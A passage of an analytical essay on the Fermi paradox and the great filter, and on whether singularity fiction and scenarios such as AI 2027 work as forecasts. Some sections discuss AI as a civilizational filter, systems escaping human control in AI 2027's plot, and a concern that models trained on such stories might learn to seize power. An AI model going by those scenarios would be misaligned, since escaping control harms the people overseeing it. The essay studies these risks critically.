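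He thinks competition generally works against silence, because those who expand come to outnumber those who don't. He adds that even people absorbed in virtual worlds would want more matter and energy to run better computers, and would spread out in case of a local disaster. To prevent expansion, every civilization would need to control reproduction and the spread of ideas among all its members.

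Suppose we grant the defender an even chance that some law forces transcendence on every civilization, and do the same for self-destruction. Without such a law, each of the 1,000 civilizations has a 1 per cent chance of staying visible, so silence is practically impossible. Each explanation then has a 50 per cent chance of producing silence, instead of 100. Transcendence ends up at 10 per cent, where it started, and rarity at 80.

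### How much of the filter is behind us

Hanson uses the term "great filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will give rise to a visible civilization. He lists nine stages, from the right kind of star, through simple cells, sex and tool-using animals, to an explosion of colonies across space. Humanity is at the eighth. No civilization around any of the billion trillion stars in the observable universe seems to have reached the ninth, so at least one stage must be far harder to reach than it looks. The easier the earlier stages were, the less likely we are to reach the last one.

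In September 1996 a member of the Extropians' circle suggested that the filter might lie ahead, at the singularity. Hanson replied that humanity would then have only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonization, which he called "a truly terrifying prospect". But this is the chance of expanding, not of surviving, and a civilization that transcended might be content even though it would fail to pass Hanson's filter.

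Hanson suspects that most of the filter is in biology. He counts roughly nine hard steps in the evolution of life on Earth and adds two more requirements, having a suitable planet and not destroying ourselves. If each of the eleven had a 1 per cent chance, about one star in 10²² would complete them all, which is enough to explain an empty universe of 10²¹ stars.

Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled, but this may not mean that life starts easily. Hanson explains why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar nearly always fails, but when he succeeds, the three hardest locks take him an average of 12 to 15 minutes each, because he can finish in time only if he is lucky with all three. Only planets where every step towards intelligent life succeeded have observers,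 so the time a hard step took on Earth doesn't show how hard it was.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, tried to calculate how surprised we should be. The usual tool is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of civilizations we could detect in the Galaxy:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three terms are the fractions of those habitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is the average number of years a civilization stays detectable.

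Most people use a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. Sandberg and his colleagues show the effect of this using a made-up example in which nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance of a civilization at any star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because sometimes several factors are low together. Using single guesses leaves out this possibility.

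For the real equation they used ranges that reflect what scientists know, and the range for the origin of life was by far the widest. They found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy before considering the silence. Including it raised the figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the evidence used. Radio searches of nearby stars hardly change the figure because they cover so little, but the absence of settlers raises it a lot. On this analysis, a starting probability of 40 per cent for rarity is, if anything, too low.

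In their model, the silence cuts the median estimate of life's chances of arising by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it cuts the median estimate of how long civilizations last by about half at most. The estimate of life's chances changes more because it was the most uncertain to begin with. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

Defenders of transcendence have one good reply. The model assumes that between 1 and 100 per cent of intelligent species become detectable, so it gives little weight to a law that hides nearly all of them. Sandberg and his colleagues say that their conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain. The fraction does seem more uncertain than the model allows, since we have only one example of life arising and none of a civilization older than our own.

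### Expanders we can't see yet

The first table also oversimplified by giving visible expansion no chance of producing silence. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilizations that spread at a constant speed, visibly change the places they occupy, and stop only when they meet each other. If they spread nearly as fast as light, few observers see them before they arrive. An observer a billion light years from a civilization expanding at half the speed of light has a billion years between first seeing it and meeting it. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the interval is only 110 million years. At such speeds, most places from which the expansion could be seen have already been overrun, so they contain no observers like us.

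They estimate each of their model's three parameters from an observation: the timing of major events in Earth's history, the present date and the absence of any visible expansion. They conclude that such civilizations are spreading at more than half the speed of light and already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Our descendants, if they expand too, could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These civilizations start very far apart, and each would eventually hold at least 100,000 galaxies.

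The model is attractive mainly because it explains why we are so early. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times longer than Earth has a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise long after ours, unless planets around such stars are unsuitable. But if expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, they will prevent others from arising later, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must be early.

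Transcendence doesn't explain why we appeared so early. If every civilization turned inward, space would stay free and new civilizations would keep arising for trillions of years. Simple rarity doesn't explain our early date either, so the odds between the two don't change, but both become less likely relative to the hypothesis that expanding civilizations exist far away.

On Hanson and colleagues' middle estimates, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each one that expands before we should expect even one other civilization in the whole past of our Galaxy. To expect 1,000, the ratio must exceed ten million to one. If this model is roughly right, anyone who defends transcendence by proposing a thousand transcended civilizations in our Galaxy has to believe that fewer than one civilization in ten million ever expands.

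### If machines are the filter

The nearest rival to transcendence is that civilizations build superhuman machines and die of it. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI progresses much faster than space travel. A civilization therefore meets the dangers of AI, from automated nuclear war to a machine that finds its makers a nuisance, while it is still confined to one planet. He puts its detectable lifetime at 100 to 200 years. Using optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, he gets

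N ≈ 0.01 L,

which gives one or two civilizations in the Galaxy at a time. We would be very lucky to find them.

A year later Garrett explained the same silence by transcendence, again with AI determining the timescale. The silence is also consistent with this explanation, because a civilization that disappears after 150 years looks the same from Earth whether it died out or transcended.

For a technology to be the filter, nearly every civilization must discover it and nearly every discovery must lead to disaster, two conditions that Sotos quotes from Nick Bostrom. A temporary collapse would not be enough, because Bostrom considers even a thousand-year recovery, like Europe's after the fall of Rome, trivial on this timescale, as Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports.

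AI has particular trouble meeting the second condition, because the machines may outlive the disaster. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that if machines replace their makers, we ought to see what the machines do next. Garrett concedes that they would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He answers that something must stop them too, because we see no such machines, but their absence is the fact he set out to explain. He also suggests that a nuclear war started by early AI would destroy machines and makers together, but this would have to happen nearly every time.

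His own equation gives one civilization for every hundred years of L, which means that a new one appears every century, or 50 million in five billion years. Each must have had less than a 1 in 70 million chance of leaving expanding machines behind for there to be even a 50 per cent chance that none did.

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), De Visscher ran the Drake equation once for biological civilizations and once for artificial ones, assuming that artificial minds are harder to produce but last longer. In his main case, the detectable intelligence in the Milky Way was artificial in 48 per cent of runs and biological in 16 per cent, and the other 36 per cent had neither. He counted galaxies with both kinds as artificial because he expected machines to spread faster, and this choice raised the artificial share. He also chose a fairly optimistic range for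 the origin of life. When he made it much more pessimistic, about 95 per cent of galaxies were empty, but machines were still more likely than biological intelligence in the rest.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, June 2026) extends the objection to transcendence. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, offers no new data, but he reasonably asks why a civilization that turned inward would not send out a few backups. He imagines ten-kilogram probes that carry archives, genomes and tools for building more probes. To reach 1 per cent of the speed of light, each would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather in nine hours.

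Ivliev argues that a backup is worth sending if pV > c, where p is the chance that a local catastrophe wipes out the civilization, V is the value it places on its own survival, and c is the value of the resources the backup uses. Since c is tiny for a civilization with automated industry in space, almost any concern for the future is enough, and minds that do most of their thinking at home would still have the resources to send one. The inequality leaves out the chance that a distant copy grows into a rival, which a careful mind might fear more than a local catastrophe. But non-exclusivity helps Ivliev here, since he needs only a few civilizations to take that risk.

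He concludes that no old civilization of this kind ever arose within reach of us. This is harder to accept, because he also expects its probes to be small, inactive and nearly impossible to notice. Nobody has searched the asteroids for ten-kilogram objects, so we don't yet know the probes are absent.

Astronomers have also searched whole galaxies for the waste heat of very large structures. Sandberg and colleagues report that the Ĝ survey examined 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Combined with some guesses about how often civilizations would get that far, this result raises their estimate of the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52 to 66 per cent. The result doesn't count against transcendence in particular, because a mind that enclosed a single star in a galaxy of 100 billion would change the galaxy's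 output by one part in 100 billion, which is too little for the survey to detect.

### How soon is "near"?

Even if all civilizations transcend, they need only do so before they expand visibly to explain the lack of settlers. In 1998 Hanson allowed humanity up to a million years to start expanding visibly, and in 2021 he and his colleagues allowed up to ten million.

Garrett's equation lets us estimate the tighter limit that radio silence sets. Suppose that a new civilization appears every hundred years, that each broadcasts until it transcends, and that astronomers would by now have noticed one in a thousand of those on the air. (The last figure is a guess.)

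| Years before transcendence | Civilizations on the air at once | Expected detections | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If civilizations are that common, we can rule out that they broadcast for a million years. But someone who thought 50 years and 10,000 years equally likely before considering the silence would now give 50 years a probability of only 52 per cent. If civilizations are less common, or give up loud transmitters for other reasons, the silence changes that probability even less.

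The best argument for an early date adds a premise about engineering. Ivliev guesses that humanity will be able to build self-extending industry in space, and launch interstellar probes, in 50 to 200 years. If nearly every civilization would start expanding at that point, and none has, then transcendence must usually come first, which would put ours within about two centuries. But that limit depends on his engineering estimate, which he calls heuristic, and doubling the estimate would double the limit. Two centuries is also still far from Vinge's 2030.

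### The fact that we exist

The calculations so far have used only the sky as evidence. We also know that we exist, and philosophers disagree about how to use that fact. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as everyone at our stage of civilization. On the self-indication assumption, you should also favour theories in proportion to the number of observers like you that would exist if they were true.

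The choice of assumption greatly changes the result. Suppose that one civilization reaches our stage if rarity is true, and 1,000 do if civilizations usually destroy themselves or usually transcend. With the self-sampling assumption and a group made up only of people at our stage, the first table doesn't change. With the self-indication assumption, self-destruction and transcendence each gain a factor of 1,000, so rarity falls from 67 per cent to 0.2 per cent and the other two rise to just under 50 per cent each. This moves the filter from our past to our future without any new observation. Hanson and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which the self-indication assumption favours a larger number of quiet civilizations for each one that expands.

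Transcendence still has to deal with non-exclusivity. If each of the 1,000 civilizations has an independent 1 per cent chance of staying visible, the chance that all of them go unseen is about 1 in 23,000. That outweighs the factor of 1,000 that transcendence gains from their number under the self-indication assumption. The assumption can therefore outweigh the silence only if something forces the same end on nearly all of them, or if there are far fewer of them.

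Many people distrust the assumption for this reason. Bostrom objects that a philosopher could use it to declare one of two physical theories practically certain, and an experiment to decide between them unnecessary, merely because that theory implies a trillion times more observers.

The self-sampling assumption also runs into a problem if you widen the group to include every mind that will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If civilization ends after 200 billion lives, you had a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion. If it transcends and goes on to 200 trillion lives, you had one in 2,000. Your early place then favours self-destruction over transcendence by a thousand to one. Hanson's expanding civilizations face the same difficulty, and Aaronson notes that Hanson simply assumes that our experience is of the early, human kind. Merging into a single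 mind could remove the difficulty for a transcended civilization, if you count minds rather than thoughts.

Neither the self-indication assumption nor the self-sampling assumption implies that transcendence comes early. Under the self-indication assumption, hypotheses are weighted by the number of civilizations that reach our stage, and that number is the same whether they transcend 50 years later or 50,000. The self-sampling assumption does favour a short future if the group is ordinary human beings. In the simplest version of the argument, there is an even chance that fewer people are still to be born than the roughly 100 billion who have already lived, but at today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another 100 billion would take nearly 800 years. The argument would also be just as strong if we could see many alien civilizations.

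### Discoveries that would move the odds

Hanson thinks that most evidence of aliens would be bad news. When he wrote *The Great Filter*, a team had recently claimed to find traces of microbes in a meteorite from Mars, which most scientists now doubt. If life had started separately on two planets around one star, starting life would have to be easy, and more of the filter would lie ahead. If half of rarity's original 40 per cent came from the difficulty of starting life, such a find would remove that half. Rarity would then fall from 67 per cent to 50, and self-destruction and transcendence would rise to 25 per cent each. But the microbes would have to be clearly unrelated to life on Earth, because rocks travel between planets and could have carried life from one to the other.

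| Discovery | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Microbes elsewhere, unrelated to life on Earth | Rarity falls; self-destruction and transcendence rise together |
| A radio signal from a young civilization nearby | The same, but much more strongly |
| Ruins of a technological civilization | Self-destruction gains on transcendence |
| An old probe in the solar system | Quiet expansion gains; a universal turn inward is wrong |
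| A galaxy glowing with waste heat | Visible expansion returns, and the other explanations can't be universal |
| Thousands of suitable planets without life | Rarity gains |

Astronomers searching for alien signals usually hope to learn from the senders. Hanson would worry more the closer the sender was, because two civilizations so near each other would mean that a great many reach our stage and almost none go on to spread widely through space.

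None of the more likely discoveries would do much to distinguish transcendence from self-destruction. Microbes wouldn't be evidence for either, and a signal that suddenly stopped could result from both. Ruins would be some evidence of self-destruction, but a civilization that moved its minds elsewhere might also leave them.

The claim that transcendence comes soon is easier to test, at least in one direction, because a single civilization could count heavily against it. If astronomers detected a signal whose senders had clearly been using radio for 100,000 years, those senders would have stayed recognisable for a thousand times longer than Garrett's early AI era lasts. A defender could call them an exception. It would be somewhat odd for the first civilization found to be an exception, but less so than it sounds, because the civilizations that use radio for longest are also the easiest to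 find.

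## What stories are worth as forecasts

Most people know the singularity from novels and films rather than from charts of computer hardware. Vinge moved freely between stories and forecasts. His notes for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* list possible futures as "What if" questions, and under the one about intelligence amplification he put two short stories, Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" and his own "Bookworm, Run!". A story used this way illustrates a possibility, but treating it as a reason to expect that possibility is much more doubtful.

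### What a plot makes its author notice

A trend line projects how much of something there will be, but not what people will do about it. An author has to work out what people will do in order to carry a story from one year to the next.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote a year-by-year account of the near future in 2021, called "What 2026 Looks Like". In a 2025 interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he said that writing it forced him to consider what chatbots would say about their own feelings once huge numbers of people were asking. He guessed that companies would train them to give a bland official line, and that customers would then complain that the chatbots were boring. He doesn't think he would have considered any of this otherwise.

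His favourite example came from a war game in which the players used advanced AI to invent a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made possible a treaty that nobody would have trusted before. The president also used the detector to test the loyalty of his own people, and a coup and a countercoup followed. The game is a good reason to think that such a detector would change politics very quickly if it worked, though it isn't evidence that one will work.

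Writing a story can also expose flaws in a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they help. For example, someone writing a story about a rule that companies must pause when a model becomes dangerous has to decide who notices the danger, who can order the pause, and why a rival company doesn't carry on.

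Failure to make a story work has probably exposed a real problem, but a working story is much weaker evidence about the future, because making a story coherent is part of a novelist's job and a coherent story can still be false.

### Five likely steps

Suppose a novelist writes a plot with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do.

| Step | Chance that the story is still true |
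|---|---|
| A company builds an AI system that does most of its programming | 80% |
| The company's research speeds up greatly | 64% |
| A foreign government steals the system | 51% |
| The two governments race instead of negotiating | 41% |
| The system escapes human control | 33% |

A reader can find every step of a story plausible even though the story as a whole is probably false. If a story has five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the chance that the whole story is true is about one in three. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

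Readers don't usually notice that a story becomes less probable as it gains details. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, though the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, as plots supply reasons for their events.

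Each detail added to a prediction is another chance to be wrong. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge mentioned a big-budget film of *The Lord of the Rings* from around the turn of the century, as the blog post *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* (2025) points out. The first of the real films came out in 2001, but Vinge was wrong to add that George Lucas made it.

The multiplication can mislead sceptics too. The 33 per cent in the table is the chance that every step of that particular story happens. The chance of losing control is higher, because a system could also escape human control without any theft or race. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of each step in a detailed scenario and gets a number near zero has shown only that the future will almost certainly differ from that scenario in some way.

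Yudkowsky also complained, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), that more than half the people he tried to introduce to the subject of advanced AI responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that fiction writers can't write "I don't know", even when that is the honest answer. He illustrated this with a mock adventure scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

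Yudkowsky thought that using stories as forecasts did the most damage before anyone weighed any evidence. If the plot of *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities, and each bit of evidence halves the field, it takes 98 bits to narrow the field to four. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to find the few possibilities worth considering, and people who start by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped that step. Films are also a skewed sample of possible futures. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

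Viewers treat films like *Terminator* as historical precedents, as if the events had happened on another planet much like ours, even though few believe them. As Yudkowsky noted, *Terminator* fans didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the film's nuclear war. He caught himself treating a novel the same way. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to add much intelligence. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone who didn't exist. Vinge may have limited Tunç's abilities because readers couldn't have followed him otherwise.

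Some critics took the argument as an attack on fiction. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) quotes Jim Fehlinger, who complained that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. His complaint isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who allowed that an author's choices are some evidence of what the author expects. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the author was trying to be right.

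### San Diego in 2025

Vinge tried fairly hard to forecast the near future in *Rainbows End* (2006), which is set in San Diego in 2025. Its hero, the poet Robert Gu, has recovered from Alzheimer's disease and has to take remedial classes at a high school because the world has changed so much. He joins a group of elderly academics who want to save the university library from a company that is shredding the books to digitise them.

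That year is over, so we can score some of the details, giving half a point for things that exist but are far less widespread than in the book.

| In the novel | In the real 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Many people earn small sums from casual jobs that they find online | Common | 1 |
| Driverless cars drop you off and go to their next passenger | On sale in several American cities, though not yet in San Diego | ½ |
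| A company destroys books in order to scan them | AI companies did this, but with books they had bought, not a university's library | ½ |
| People wear computers that cover the world with shared images | Smart glasses existed, but few people used them | 0 |
| People send messages without speaking or visibly typing | Nearly everyone still typed on a phone | 0 |
| Doctors can reverse Alzheimer's disease | The newest drugs only slowed it modestly | 0 |

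Two correct predictions out of six is not bad for a novel published before the first iPhone, but the score depends a good deal on who is judging. It rises to three if ordinary texting counts as silent messaging. Lemire (2015), in *Revisiting Vernor Vinge´s “predictions” for 2025*, assessed the predictions ten years before they were due and was already sure of the one about casual work. He found nothing close to Vinge's augmented reality, but thought delivery drones were "right on target". By 2025, Amazon's drones were delivering in only a handful of places.

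The strangest forecast to come true is the destructive scanning of books. *We Had to Destroy the Library in Order To Save It* (Campus Technology, 2007) includes an excerpt from Vinge in which a machine tears through library shelves while cameras photograph the shreds from every angle. In June 2025 an American judge described how Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Vinge foresaw that books would be destroyed to scan them, but not that the scans would be used to train language models.

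That machine is the novel's biggest omission. Vinge had spent decades thinking about artificial minds, but people in his San Diego mostly get help from networks of other people. Rabbit, the one character who may be an artificial mind, is a mystery even to the intelligence services that hire it. The novel would have prepared readers for the glasses of the real 2025, but not for teenagers asking chatbots to do their homework.

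*Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* is more favorable to Vinge, and suggests that he was right about most of what he predicted but too early, perhaps by twenty or thirty years. That may be true, but almost any failed prediction can be excused as early, and much of the disagreement about the singularity is about its date.

The novel is much better on how people react. The same post praises it for foreseeing how easily children take to new technology and how powerful online fans would become. It is also easier now than in 2006 to imagine experts in late middle age finding their skills worthless. The truth of these observations depends little on the gadgets, and no trend line would have produced them. But Vinge doesn't mark which parts he means as forecasts. The library in the novel also walks, in a way, on its earthquake-proof supports, and it shouldn't count against him that the real one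 hasn't moved.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of them in February 2027, and by the end of that year the systems are better than people at everything. In one ending, the United States and China race and the systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down and keep control.

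Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be readable. "The fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours", they explain on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. According to the scenario's introduction, they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 readers. They finished the catastrophic ending before adding the hopeful one.

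Writing a scenario still forced them to choose details they couldn't know. They had J. D. Vance win the 2028 presidential election because the story needed a president, though Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that nobody on the team was confident Vance would even run.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. Something that takes 18 months instead of the predicted 12, for example, is moving at 67 per cent of the scenario's speed. Overall, they estimated that progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule.

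| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score started at 72 per cent, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The revenue forecast was very accurate. Weighting all the predictions equally would have given an average of 75 per cent, but nearly half of them were about computing power. To its credit, the team averaged by category instead, which gave a lower figure.

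Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. The two figures aren't comparable, because the team had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the ones about benchmarks in mid-2025, where they had done badly. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that reality was catching up with the story.

A single prediction can get very different grades depending on what it is compared with. Progress on METR's time horizon for 80 per cent reliability was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start.

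In August the team also reported some clear misses. The scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", has the Chinese government combine the country's AI research into a national project, but the team had seen no sign of this. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. That may be true, but people tend to question the measure after a bad result.

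The grades are respectable, and better than most people could have managed in April 2025, but they test the story much less than they seem to. *AI 2027* says that its forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending straight lines, and that the climb to superhuman ability in 2027 could happen up to five times slower or faster than it describes. So the graded part is mostly trend extrapolation with a plot added afterwards. The part about the singularity, where the theft, the race and the machines' own aims decide what happens, can't be graded yet. The largest political development predicted before the end of August 2026 was "China Wakes Up", and it didn't happen.

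Critics had challenged the forecast's foundations long before it was graded. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) examined the model behind the dates, which is only about 300 lines of code. titotal objected in particular to the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whatever its starting length, so this assumption largely determines the forecast.

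The team answered that publishing an imperfect model lets other people find its faults, which is what happened. Titotal found the team helpful and open to criticism. Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. His own forecast for the first superhuman programmer was later than the model's, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and in August 2026 he was glad he had made that allowance.

Other critics dislike the form itself. According to Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, they complain that the scenario hides how much influence people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable. Kokotajlo accepts part of this. He told her, "The more claims you add on, the less likely it gets", and called the chance of this exact scenario extremely small. He wants more stories, so that readers see many possible futures instead of one. That would help, but a contest the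 team held for alternative scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

"What 2026 Looks Like" is the best evidence that a careful author can forecast well with a story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years it predicted. But people remember it because it turned out well. If a hundred researchers had written such accounts in 2021, a few would probably look prescient by luck. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have matched it, but nobody can check because very few of them wrote anything down.

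### The Rapture for nerds

If the singularity is a religious story told in technical terms, its appeal may come from something other than the evidence. Some Protestants believe in the Rapture, when Christ will suddenly lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Ken MacLeod's joke about "the Rapture for nerds" works because the two stories are so similar. In the singularity story, a greater intelligence arrives soon, history as we know it ends, and those who are ready live forever. The mass disappearance in *Marooned in Realtime* even leaves a few people behind. In a 1999 chapter called *The Singularity*, Stewart Brand, a founder of the Long Now Foundation, reported that some enthusiasts themselves spoke of a "techno-rapture" and had more or less agreed on 2035 as its date.

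Joshua Raulerson's 2013 literary study *Singularities* treats the singularity as a cultural idea that appears in both fiction and talk about real technology. A critic can ask which hopes and fears the idea serves without deciding whether the singularity will happen.

MacLeod's joke doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, because a claim's resemblance to a religious hope has no bearing on whether it is true. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years, including in myths and religions, and those dreams were no evidence of whether an aircraft would work. Evidence about whether machines will soon exceed people has to come from studying machines. In MacLeod's own novel *The Cassini Division*, the idea is more than a joke, since the uploaded minds are real and have taken over Jupiter.

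The resemblance to religion is also loose in places. Kurzweil's version, with its promise of immortality, fits well. But Vinge thought the human era would end and wasn't at all sure that anyone would be saved, and *AI 2027* has one ending that is an apocalypse and another that is largely about government deliberations. If ruin counts as a sign of religion as well as rescue, because religions have hells and last judgments, then nearly any forecast of a great change will qualify.

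The charge is still useful for judging testimony. Suppose that a certain kind of enthusiast would have a 90 per cent chance of believing in the singularity if it were coming, and an 80 per cent chance if it weren't. If you started at 50 per cent, learning that such a person believes in it should raise your estimate to only about 53 per cent. The more a belief comforts or flatters the people who hold it, the less the number of believers counts as evidence. This applies only to their conviction, since you can check any measurement they show you.

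One version of the charge, that wishful thinking sets the dates of forecasts, can be tested. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that some of her colleagues expected people to be able to upload their minds at about the time they would turn 70, just soon enough to be saved. If this were generally true, forecasts would cluster near the end of each forecaster's expected life. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in their collection of AI predictions and didn't find it. Hope therefore doesn't seem to explain the dates people give, though it may well explain why some of them take up the subject.

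Sceptics also have wishes, since it is comforting to think that your job, your savings and your children's education will matter in twenty years as they do now. The LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor accused their readers of this kind of wishful thinking, which MacLeod's joke had attributed to believers in the singularity.

More worryingly, Brand observed that "the mere prospect of a technological Singularity changes behavior". If people regard everything beyond a certain date as unknowable, they stop planning for it. He wrote that speed becomes admirable, and that what people would once have called reckless becomes "swift and decisive action".

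Kokotajlo has the same worry about his own work. He told Sun that AI companies may use *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, and may cite the race with China it describes as a reason to cut corners on safety. His defence is that they would find another excuse without it, and that people can't avoid a danger they haven't heard of. He was less worried that AI systems trained on his story might learn to seize power. He said companies should remove such stories from the training data, but compared them to raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, which would be a reason not to board it at all.

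These effects make a story about the singularity harder to grade than a story about smart glasses. Brand assumed that people would somehow avoid the singularity, and thought that warning about it early was one way to do so. If *AI 2027* alarms governments enough that they stop the race in time, its catastrophic ending will never happen. A critic in 2031 could then call that ending a failed prediction, but the outcome alone wouldn't show whether *AI 2027* had been wrong about the danger or had helped to prevent it.
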